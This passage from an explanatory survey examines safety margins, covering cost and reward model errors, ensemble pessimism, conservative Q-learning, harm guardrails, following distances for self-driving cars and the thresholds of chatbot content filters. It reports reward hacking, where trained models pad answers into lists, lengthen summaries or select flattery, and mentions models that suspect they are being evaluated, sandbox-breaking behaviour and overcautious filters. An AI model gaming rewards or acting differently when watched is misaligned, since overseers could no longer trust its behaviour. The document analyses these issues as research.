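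Dai and colleagues' cost models classified 95.62% of answers correctly in the first round and about 85% in the next two. A scorer that wrongly flagged 14% of harmless answers and missed 14% of harmful ones would flag at least 14% of any model's output, even if none of it was harmful. Yet only 1% to 3% of the HC-RLHF models' answers were flagged. Although the scorers differ, such a low rate suggests that a scorer's accuracy on ordinary test data is a poor guide to its accuracy on a trained model's answers. Those answers may be easier to judge, since many are clear refusals, or training may have steered the model toward harmful answers that the scorer fails to flag.

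Some outputs suggest that high scores can be misleading. In one prompt from Chaudhary and colleagues, a review calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off at "The acting". Their risk-averse model continued with "was fantastic and I loved", which scored much better than the ordinarily trained model's output. The continuation is positive, as the scoring required, but it makes little sense in the review.

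Liu and colleagues also report oddly similar harmlessness scores for two very different models. Before the safety training, the worst fifth of answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, scored −2.70. Pythia-70M, which is more than a hundred times smaller and not a chat model, scored −2.83. After training, the scores were 8.68 and 8.54. The two models are unlikely to handle harmful requests almost equally well, so the score probably misses much of what distinguishes a good answer from a bad one.

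Evaluating with a separate language model makes it less likely that the same error affects both training and evaluation. When Liu and colleagues did this, the judge model rated the model trained specially for α = 0.2 more harmless than the adjustable model in 56.4% of comparisons, although the cost model had scored them almost equally. But a judge model also makes errors, and a comparison shows only which of two answers is better, so both may still be above the limit.

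Human ratings are the most direct check, and the fall in harmful answers from 53.08% to 2.45% in Safe RLHF is the strongest evidence that limiting average cost works. But human raters also disagree, and Dai and colleagues report an agreement rate of 66.53% on safety. Liu and colleagues suggest asking people to score several answers to each prompt and averaging the worst scores, which would test a tail objective directly.

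Developers could also use human ratings in the final safety test. If people rated 300 randomly chosen answers and found none harmful, the true rate of harmful answers would be below about 1% with 95% confidence, regardless of the cost model's errors. The raters could still make mistakes, and the test could miss harms that occur in fewer than about one answer in a hundred. To detect those, people would have to read thousands of answers.

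## Experiments on uncertain rewards: penalising what the model does not know

Training can exploit errors in a learned reward, just as it can with a learned cost, and a larger sample of scores does not reveal them. One response is to estimate the uncertainty in each reward and subtract a margin for it. An answer then needs an estimated reward high enough to outweigh the likely error.

### How optimisation finds the errors

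The simplest way to optimise a reward is best-of-*n* selection. A language model writes *n* answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and that quality and error follow bell curves with the same spread. On average, half of the winner's lead over a typical answer is error, because an error that raises the score helps an answer win as much as real quality does.

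Quality still rises with *n* in this case, at half the rate of the score. It can fall if the large errors occur in one particular kind of answer. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains flattery that the reward model scores far too highly. The highest-scoring of 10 answers is flattering about 1% of the time, the highest-scoring of 1,000 about 63% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 5,000 more than 99% of the time. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect.

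*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that the learned score usually keeps rising throughout training, while true quality improves for a while and then often declines. Researchers call this *over-optimisation* or reward hacking. Gao and colleagues had studied it in a simulation where a large "gold" reward model replaced human judges and labelled the data for smaller reward models. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

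### Subtracting the spread

To estimate the uncertainty, developers can train several reward models, known as an ensemble, and see how far they disagree. They then optimise

$$\text{mean score} - k \times \text{standard deviation of the scores},$$

or simply the lowest score. Here is an invented example with two answers, three reward models and $k = 1$:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus deviation | Lowest |
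|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 3 |
| Answer B | 1 | 5 | 9 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1 |

Answer B has the higher mean, mostly because Model 3 scores it so highly. The penalty reverses the choice for any $k$ above about 0.41, and so does comparing the answers by their lowest scores. If Model 3's score for B is accurate, the margin has left the user with a much worse answer.

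Coste and colleagues subtract the variance instead of the standard deviation. That makes the weight harder to interpret, because multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100.

The scores must also share a zero point, which comparisons between answers do not determine. If Model 1 scored everything 10 points lower, its score would always be the lowest, and it alone would determine which answer is chosen. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

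### What pessimism guarantees

The theory behind such penalties comes from *offline* reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed set of records, such as hospital records, and can't try anything new. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) begins with a single decision, where the natural method is to choose the action with the highest average reward in the data.

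Suppose one action has a true mean reward of 1 and appears 100 times in the data. Twenty others have a true mean of 0 and appear once each. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1, there is about a 96% chance that at least one of the twenty has a higher observed average than the good action. Subtracting three standard errors from each average lowers the good action's score by 0.3 and each of the others' by 3, and the chance of a wrong choice falls to about 0.2%.

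Let $\hat\mu(a)$ be the estimated reward of action $a$, $\mu(a)$ the true one, and $\Gamma(a)$ the penalty. The guarantee requires that, with high probability, every estimate is within its penalty of the truth. If $\hat a$ is the action with the highest penalised estimate and $a^*$ is the best action, then

$$\mu(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat\mu(\hat a) - \Gamma(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat\mu(a^*) - \Gamma(a^*) \;\ge\; \mu(a^*) - 2\,\Gamma(a^*).$$

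The first and last steps follow from the accuracy of the estimates, and the middle one holds because $\hat a$ has the highest penalised estimate. The chosen action is therefore worse than the best one by at most $2\,\Gamma(a^*)$, which does not depend on the uncertainty of the other actions.

For decisions in sequence, Jin and colleagues work backwards from the last step and subtract the penalty at each one. With $H$ steps, the loss of expected reward compared with the best policy $\pi^*$ (a policy is a rule for choosing actions) is at most

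$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\bigl[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\bigr],$$

where $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the situation and action at step $h$. The average is over the path that the best policy would follow, so the data need to cover that path well but can neglect everything else. When they do, and the rewards and transitions are linear in known features, the loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt K$ with $K$ recorded sequences. If the records contain nothing like the best policy, $\Gamma$ is large along its path and the bound says very little. Jin and colleagues also prove that in the linear case no method can do much better with the same data.

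### Conservative Q-learning

Neural networks provide no simple count of how often an action has appeared, so early practical methods introduced pessimism in other ways. Q-learning estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. For each recorded step, it adds the reward received to the estimated value of the action that scores highest in the next situation. If the data don't include that action, its value is a guess. If the guess is too high, the policy favours that action, and the error spreads to the estimates for earlier steps.

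Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the training loss that lowers the values of actions the new policy favours and raises those of recorded actions. With a separate table entry for each action, an update gives

$$Q(s,a) = \text{usual target} - c\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a\mid s)} - 1\right),$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{data}}$ are the probabilities of the action under the new policy and in the data, and $c$ is the strength of the penalty. An action that the policy takes 60% of the time and the data contain 10% of the time loses $5c$. One that the policy takes 20% of the time and the data contain 80% of the time gains $0.75c$. Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a large enough $c$, the estimated value of the policy as a whole is no higher than its true value. A stricter version without the raising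 term bounds every action's value, but its estimates are lower still.

The method adds about 20 lines of code. On simulated robots, where a score of 100 is roughly expert level, it matched or slightly beat earlier methods when the data came from a single policy. Its advantage was much larger when the data came from a mix of policies. For a one-legged hopping robot with data from random and expert control, it scored 110.5, while the best alternative scored 11.1. With 1% of the recorded play from the Atari game Q\*bert, it scored 14,012, compared with 384 for the best alternative. With 10% of the records, it still led on three of five games but trailed on the other two.

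The known drawback of conservative Q-learning is excessive caution, partly because its penalty depends on an action's share of the data rather than the number of examples. If the best action makes up 1% of the data, a policy that always takes it incurs a penalty of $99c$, whether the dataset holds 10 examples of the action or 10,000. The penalty in Jin and colleagues' theory would be about 32 times smaller with 10,000 examples than with 10. Conservative Q-learning thus penalises departures from recorded behaviour, which is only a rough substitute for penalising uncertainty. Developers can lower $c$ as data accumulate, as the theory supports, but the formula does not include this adjustment.

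*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) reduces the excess by using recorded rewards over several steps instead of one, which keeps the values closer to those of the policy that collected the data. Kim and Oh report that their method performs at least as well as that policy, and that it consistently outperforms single-step methods on the same family of robot benchmarks.

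### Ensembles of reward models in 2023

Coste and colleagues applied the idea to language models. They used the simulation with a gold reward model, which had 7 billion parameters, and trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on 46,000 prompts. The models in each ensemble had the same data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. In some experiments, Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the labels because human raters often disagree.

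In best-of-*n* selection with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 70–75% with noisy ones, compared with single reward models. Using the ensemble's plain mean led to over-optimisation when labels were noisy, but penalising variance or using the lowest score did not with either kind of label.

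Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two cautious objectives reduced it but did not remove it unless Coste and colleagues also penalised the language model for straying from its original behaviour. A penalty weight of 0.01 was then enough, with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. In this experiment, the margin for uncertainty therefore made the larger, more harmful penalty unnecessary. An ensemble of four reward models gave most of the benefit, and a fifth added little.

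Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on human preferences, and their results were less encouraging. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, and then turned each into five reward models, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. An ensemble could combine five reward models with separate initial training (pretraining) or five with the same pretraining.

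Within each size, the 25 models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, with standard deviations of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet two models with separate pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best, both for summaries and for helpful dialogue. For summaries chosen by the largest reward models, these were the shares that a still larger reward model preferred to the original model's output:

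| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models with shared pretraining, mean score | 87.3% |
| Five models with separate pretraining, mean score | 90% |

These ensembles used the plain mean, which was usually the best way to combine scores or close to it. Subtracting the standard deviation helped slightly with smaller models on summaries, and taking the lowest score was worse overall. Much of the gain therefore came from averaging, which cancels independent errors, and little came from the safety margin.

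The language models also exploited errors shared by every member of the ensemble. About 8% of the answers in the dialogue data were lists, compared with about 50% of the model's answers after training against an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward measured factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims can contain fewer mistakes.

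Coste and colleagues' simulation probably favoured ensembles more than real human labels would. It reversed labels at random, which creates errors with no common direction, whereas human preferences for length or a tidy format bias every reward model in the same way.

### The cost of diversity

An ensemble of five reward models requires five rounds of reward training and scores every answer five times. Pretraining each model separately takes far more compute, and few developers would do it just to get a better reward.

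Some ensembles reduce computation by sharing most of the network among their members. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one reward model three output layers, each producing its own score. In a simulation with a gold reward model, this reached about the same gold reward as three separate models. The shared model needed one pass through the data, while the separate models had three each, or nine in total. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which members with their own small adjustments throughout the network resisted reward hacking better than members that differed only in the output layer. It also warns that any single reward model can inherit systematic biases. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest a concern about all these shared designs, because the more the members share, the more errors they are likely to have in common.

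Other recent methods build caution into the reward or into the choice of answers. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a reward model to be pessimistic, then train the language model to maximise that reward with no penalty for moving away from the original data. On a standard summarisation dataset, the language model moved far from that data and still performed well. Such a penalty discourages good and bad changes alike, so removing it could recover some of the quality usually lost to caution. However, a single summarisation task is limited evidence that the approach works in general.

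*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the penalty to best-of-*n* selection, choosing the answer with the highest reward minus a multiple of its estimated uncertainty. The language model needs no retraining, but the uncertainty estimate has to be higher for answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) instead uses uncertainty during training, estimating it either with an ensemble or by prompting a language model.

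### What disagreement measures

The reward models in an ensemble share some of their error, and the spread of their scores reflects only the part they don't share. Suppose three models score a padded, list-like answer 5.9, 6.0 and 6.1, but its true worth is 2. The standard deviation is 0.08, so the penalty weight $k$ would have to be about 49 to bring the score down to 2, which would be strong enough to reject nearly every other answer.

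Disagreement between ensemble members is a reasonable measure of epistemic uncertainty when the data are consistent with more than one answer and the members can produce different ones. For example, disagreement between the separately pretrained reward models revealed gaps in the preference data that test accuracy had hidden. Coste and colleagues found that noisy labels also increase disagreement. This increase is also partly due to missing knowledge, since more labels would reduce it.

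An ensemble's uncertainty estimate fails when its members are wrong for the same reason. They may have learned from the same biased raters or started from the same pretrained network, or they may extrapolate in the same direction far beyond the data. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training examples. Optimisation tends to move answers into that distant region, where developers most need a reliable estimate.

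In Jin and colleagues' terms, $k$ times the spread must be at least as large as the actual error for every answer the system might choose. Agreement among five networks does not establish this. Developers could test it by asking people to rate answers from the optimised model and checking whether the reward's errors increase with the spread. Ratings of the original model's answers would be less useful, because over-optimisation has not yet changed those answers.

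### An agent that assumes the worst

Theoretical work can replace the handful of trained models with a set of hypotheses broad enough to include the truth. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealised agent that assigns a probability to every model of the world in a countable set and updates these probabilities as it observes. The agent selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds $\beta$. It then follows the policy whose lowest expected reward under any of the selected models is highest.

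The agent can also ask a mentor, who may be a person, to choose an action for it. It asks at random, but more often when the mentor seems likely to earn much more reward than the agent's pessimistic estimate.

If the true model $\mu$ is in the set, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability of asking for help approaches zero. The safety result concerns any event $E$ that has never happened, provided that detecting it isn't too complex for the models in the set. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time on its own is at least

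$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the initial probability of the true model. The constant $c_E$ is the relative probability of a variant that matches the true model until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before $E$ can distinguish the two, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps the variant in the set and avoids $E$, even if no designer has described $E$ or recognised it as dangerous.

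The required $\beta$ can be extremely close to 1. If $w(\mu)$ is one in a million and $c_E$ is one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires $1-\beta$ to be at most one in 100 billion. Letting the mentor act for a period could raise the probability of the true model and relax this requirement.

The theorem also applies to good events, such as the first use of a treatment that works. For each such event, there is a variant in which the event ends all reward. If the set contains enough of these variants, every action may have a pessimistic value of zero, and the agent then hands the decision to the mentor. Without a mentor, it would have no reason to prefer one action over another. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent defers in this way only finitely often if true rewards stay above some positive minimum, but they give no limit on how long it takes to stop. They also cite 2003 experiments by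 Gaskett in which a simpler form of extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

Nobody can run the agent with a realistic set of models, because the calculations are intractable.

### A cautious bound on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply similar reasoning to a guardrail, a check that blocks an action when its probability of harm may be too high. The guardrail considers several theories of the world, each with a probability given the data and its own prediction of harm. Suppose there are three:

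| | Probability of the theory | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Theory 2 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Theory 3 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The average prediction is 7.7%, but if Theory 3 is true, the danger is 90%. The cautious rule ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction $m$ of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. Its estimate is the highest danger predicted by any theory it keeps. With $m = 0.1$, it drops Theory 3 and the estimate is 10%. With $m = 0.04$, it keeps all three theories and the estimate is 90%.

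Bengio and colleagues prove that if $m$ is less than $\delta$ times the initial probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the estimate never falls below the true probability of harm, for any action at any time. This result requires the true theory to be among the candidates. The observations don't have to be independent, so the result holds even when the agent's own choices change what it sees. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them, the agent can instead use the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. The proof does not give the number of observations needed.

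The guardrails were tested in a small simulated game. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and an explosion ended the game if a reward was too high. There were 1,024 equally likely theories of the rewards, so a 95% guarantee would need $m$ below about 0.00005. With $m$ close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely died but collected little reward. With $m$ close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions, explosions were frequent, and it usually underestimated the danger of actions whose true probability of harm was 50%. Intermediate values of $m$ performed much like the simple average over theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

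A correct bound on the risk of each action can still permit a dangerous sequence of actions. A second guardrail in the experiment was given the true theory, yet deaths were common when it allowed a 10% chance of harm per step. If each step carries a 10% chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 steps is about 93%.

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among the open problems, because a simple theory may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest that a mentor could help rule out such theories by demonstrating safe behaviour. A practical guardrail would also have to approximate the probabilities with a neural network, and an agent trained against that network might learn to exploit its errors.

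## Deployed systems and written rules: margins in practice

The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues tested relies on probabilities that nobody can yet calculate for the real world. Designers of self-driving cars use a simpler method. They make a few pessimistic assumptions about how cars brake, then calculate what distance would be safe if all those assumptions held at once.

### Following distance

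Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of such rules in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* and named it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One rule sets the minimum distance behind the car in front. It supposes that the front car brakes as hard as it can without warning. The rear car keeps accelerating until it responds, and then brakes less hard than the front car:

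$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r t + \tfrac12 a t^2 + \frac{(v_r + a t)^2}{2 b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2 b_f} \,\right]_+$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $t$ is the response time, and $a$ is the rear car's highest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at $b_r$ or harder, and the front car brakes no harder than $b_f$. A negative result is set to zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 3 m/s² and the front car's hardest braking is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 metres before it responds, and by then it is moving at 21.5 m/s. At 4 m/s² it needs another 57.8 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 25. The minimum distance is therefore 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. Everything else in the calculation stays the same if the designers assume stronger braking by the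 rear car, but the distance falls quickly:

| Assumed braking of the rear car | Minimum distance | Time gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 43 m | 2.2 s | 1,500 |
| 6 m/s² | 24 m | 1.2 s | 2,500 |
| 8 m/s² | 14 m | 0.7 s | 3,700 |

The last column is calculated for an unbroken line of cars, each 5 metres long and moving at 20 m/s. Real traffic changes lanes and slows down, so these figures are upper limits. A full motorway lane carries roughly 2,000 human-driven cars an hour. On these figures, the most cautious setting would reduce the capacity of a busy road, but the middle one would not necessarily do so.

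Most of the 43 metres comes from assuming a pessimistic combination in which the front car brakes twice as hard as the rear one. A wet road makes that combination less likely because it weakens both cars' braking. If rain limited braking to 5 m/s² for the front car and 4 m/s² for the rear car, 28 metres would be enough. The other 15 metres protect against problems that affect only the rear car, such as worn tyres or a heavy load. Soyster's plan for the lorry was expensive because it also added up worst cases that seldom occur together.

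The guarantee holds only if other road users behave within the assumed values. If the front car could brake at 10 m/s², the rear car would need a gap of 48 metres, and with only 43 it could hit the front car. The industry standard *IEEE 2846* (2022) lists the kinds of assumption that developers should make about other road users, but it leaves developers to choose the values.

A cautious car may also brake for hazards that do not exist and be hit from behind. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) described one attempt to avoid this in its report on the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Engineers at Uber were worried about false alarms in their test car, so when its software identified an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard. In Tempe, the software recognised 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent, and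 the delay used up nearly all of that time. Immediate braking might not have prevented the collision, but it would have reduced the speed of impact.

### From a safety target to a test set

The distance formula takes the positions and speeds of both cars as known. When a neural network has to recognise an object first, the designers also need to know how often it can be allowed to fail. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives this limit for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. This design study calculates the performance a detector would need, but reports no trials of one.

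The derivation starts from the harm a failure would cause. A failure with minor effects, such as a slight increase in the crew's workload, may occur at most once in 1,000 flight hours on average. An earlier safety analysis of the same system allowed at most 4 missed signs in 10,000 flights. It assumed two signs per flight, so the limit for each taxi operation is 2 in 10,000.

As the aircraft approaches a sign, the detector examines 12 images, and the system confirms the sign if at least 6 of them show it. It therefore misses the sign only when the detector fails on 7 or more images. If the detector misses each image independently with probability $p$, the chance of this is

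$$\sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{12-i}.$$

The sum reaches 2 in 10,000 when $p$ is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, where the sum is about 0.5 in 10,000. An additive margin of 0.024 on the detector's miss rate therefore gives a safety factor of 4 on the system's failure rate.

The earlier analysis had allowed a miss rate of 0.19 and required only 5 detections out of 12. By the formula above, that combination fails about 4 times in 10,000, twice the target. Pai attributes the difference to the cruder probability distribution that the earlier analysis used.

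Testing also needs a margin. Pai allows the measured miss rate to differ from the true one by 0.012, half of the 0.024, and accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error. Hoeffding's inequality, the source of some of the confidence bounds discussed earlier, then requires at least 26,393 independent images. Using the whole 0.024 would have required about 6,600. Pai notes that Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic, and a normal approximation at the 0.012 tolerance gives about 6,800 images.

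The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that misses are independent, since twelve successive images of one sign share the same fog, glare or dirt on the lens. If the detector always missed either all 12 or none, a 10% miss rate per image would mean missing one sign in ten, about 2,000 times the calculated rate. The formula can also make very demanding targets look easy to meet. With independent misses, a detector that fails on 2% of images would miss only about one sign in a billion ($792 \times 0.02^7 \times 0.98^5 \approx 9 \times 10^{-10}$), which is not credible for a real camera in real weather.

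Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but says that the independence assumption is used only to write the requirements and that the tests must use realistic sequences. This answers the objection only if someone tests the system target separately, because a detector can meet the limit for single images and still miss too many signs. Showing a failure rate below 2 in 10,000 with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 independent approaches with no missed signs. Pai also leaves out false alarms and objects that look like the sign, and says that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

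### What a cautious filter costs

Chatbot developers also have to choose a threshold for the filters that stop dangerous answers. They can measure a filter's drawbacks much more easily than the harm it prevents.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described its approach to filtering content in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Developers write a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, called a constitution, and use language models to generate training examples from it. They then train one filter for users' requests and another for the model's answers. An early version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The final version raised refusals on a sample of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. A later system, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

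Much of the saving in computation comes from screening in two stages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes this method for cybersecurity requests. A small probe reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and flags anything that seems related to cybersecurity. A separate language model examines only the flagged traffic, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block it. If the probe flagged 5% of traffic, the second check, which takes more computation, would run a twentieth as often as it would without the probe. The probe can use a very cautious threshold because its false alarms add some computation but need not affect the user.

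Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, was the first of Anthropic's most capable class of models to reach the general public. The company sold the same model with fewer safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of approved customers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filters deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, which the company calls the "safety margin", so that a harmful request that looks slightly safer than it is will still be blocked. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any previous launch, but did not give its size as a number.

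When a filter blocks a request, an older and weaker model usually answers in Fable's place. This resembles the relief valve on a pressure tank, since the system fails into a less dangerous state instead of stopping. It also makes each false alarm cheaper, so Anthropic could afford more of them. These are the changes that the company reported during 2026:

| Date | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
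| 9 June | Fable 5 released | filters trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions; most biology and chemistry requests go to Opus 4.8 |
| 30 June | new cybersecurity filter announced | more false alarms in routine coding and debugging |
| 7 August | biology filter retrained | about 85% fewer biology requests passed to a weaker model |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 released | fewer false alarms than Fable 5 at launch, but more triggers than Opus 5 |
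| 9 November | Fable 5.2 released | about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

The launch figure, from Anthropic's announcement of 9 June, is not comparable with the earlier 0.38 points because it counts sessions rather than requests. If every session had 20 requests and the filter flagged each one independently, a 5% rate for sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. In practice, flags may not be independent, because some users, such as biologists, might trigger the filter constantly while others, such as novelists, never do.

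The 5% also includes both false alarms and correct ones. Suppose one session in 10,000 is dangerous and the filter catches them all. Of a million sessions, it would flag up to 50,000, of which 100 would be dangerous. When harm is this rare, most of the people that even a good filter stops will be harmless.

### Were the thresholds relaxed?

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months while it improved the filter. By August it had rewritten the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the filter. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork now mostly reach Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still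 go to a weaker model, so professional researchers gained little.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that blocks fell in November by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If Fable 5.1 had kept the August rate for biology, the August and November reductions together would leave about 9% of the biology handovers seen at launch. This estimate is rough because the mix of users and questions changes between releases.

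A fall in blocks can have three causes, with different implications for safety. The developer may move the limit by deciding that some use is acceptable after all. For example, Fable 5.1's filters allow people to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's did not, but Anthropic continued to block the same search in compiled programs because attackers use it more often. The developer may also keep the limit and accept a smaller margin. Or the filter may become more accurate, so that a smaller margin gives the same protection, much as more test data narrows a confidence bound.

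Anthropic attributes the August change mainly to the last of these, and says that the new filter still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research requests. It says that the safeguards in the November release are as robust as before. Readers cannot confirm either claim from the number of blocks. Suppose 100 requests in 10 million are dangerous, and the old filter let through 1 of them while the new one lets through 3. If blocks also fell from 50,000 to 22,500, users would notice the improvement but probably not the two additional dangerous answers.

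The margin did not shrink in every subject. Because Fable 5.1 was more capable at cybersecurity, Anthropic chose a "wider safety margin" there, as its system card puts it, until it could make the filters more reliable. In *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, Understanding AI had expected the company to reduce false alarms while staying generally strict, and the later releases fit that expectation.

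A filter can assess a question about a virus but not the person asking it, so it has to allow for the worst plausible user. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes verified access programmes through which organisations in biomedical research and cybersecurity can apply to use Mythos instead. Checking who they are removes some of the uncertainty that made the margin necessary, but organisations have to apply and wait for access.

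### Costs beyond refusals

The filters also affect the model's performance. TechSpot reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The two are the same model, so the 5.1-point gap probably reflects the safeguards, apart from chance variation between runs. The previous release, Fable 5, scored 42%, so this loss is much smaller than the gain from one release to the next. The loss on cybersecurity tasks is larger and intended. The filters fired on every capability test Anthropic ran in that field, which left Fable 5.1 performing almost exactly like the older Opus 4.8.

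A safeguard can make a model harder for outsiders to check. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some testers also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic had begun to keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days. The company wants these records to detect misuse and find false alarms.

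According to Anthropic's support pages, the company charges for requests blocked before any output if they were flagged for biology, copying Claude's abilities into another model, or developing advanced language models. These categories had its lowest false-alarm rates as of September 2026, and the charge is meant to discourage coordinated attempts to defeat the filters. Requests blocked at that stage in other categories are free.

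Anthropic also hid one of Fable 5's filters at first, so the safeguard on requests about developing advanced language models acted without telling the user. Willison, a software developer, quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible filter, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can have a narrower target and cause very few false alarms. Anthropic concluded that this was "the wrong tradeoff" and made the filter visible. According to the revised system card, it now passes flagged requests to an Opus model, as the other filters do. The low false-alarm rate was not enough to justify hiding the filter, because users who got a worse answer without knowing why wouldn't know to rephrase the question or use another model, as they could after a visible false alarm.

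All these figures describe downsides, and most come from the company that chose the threshold. It also decides which product to measure, whether to count sessions or requests, and when to publish. The starting number for the reported 85% fall is not public. The benefit is even harder to measure, because weapons that were never built leave no record and Anthropic cannot responsibly give half its users an unfiltered model for comparison. Tests with invented harmful requests show how often a filter is triggered, but not whether a real person would have gone on to do harm or would have found the same help elsewhere. The public evidence therefore cannot establish whether the June threshold was too strict or the November one is too loose.

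### The European code

Some written rules now require a margin. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk.

Under the chapter, a developer defines measurable tiers for each such risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, and has to include a safety margin in that decision. The margin must be appropriate to the risk and take account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in three things:

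- the sources of risk, for example abilities that improve after the assessment
- the assessment itself, for example tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do
- the safeguards, for example filters that people get around or switch off

The items on this list resemble an engineer's reasons for a safety margin: the load may grow, the calculation may be wrong, and the material may be weaker than specified. But the Code has no equivalent of the factor of 1.5 in a building code. It does not specify how far below a tier a model must stay, or in what units to measure the distance. Instead, the developer proposes a margin and justifies it.

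Leaving the number out makes sense because engineers chose their factors after long experience with similar beams, and nobody has comparable experience with models that can help design viruses. A fixed number might also become obsolete within months. But without a number, two developers can both claim an appropriate margin while leaving very different amounts of room, and a regulator has no figure to compare them against.

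The second item on the list is already a practical concern. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being evaluated. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A margin based only on the spread of test scores would not cover a difference between behaviour in tests and in real use, because more tests of the same sort would share the problem.

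### Buffers in the developers' own policies

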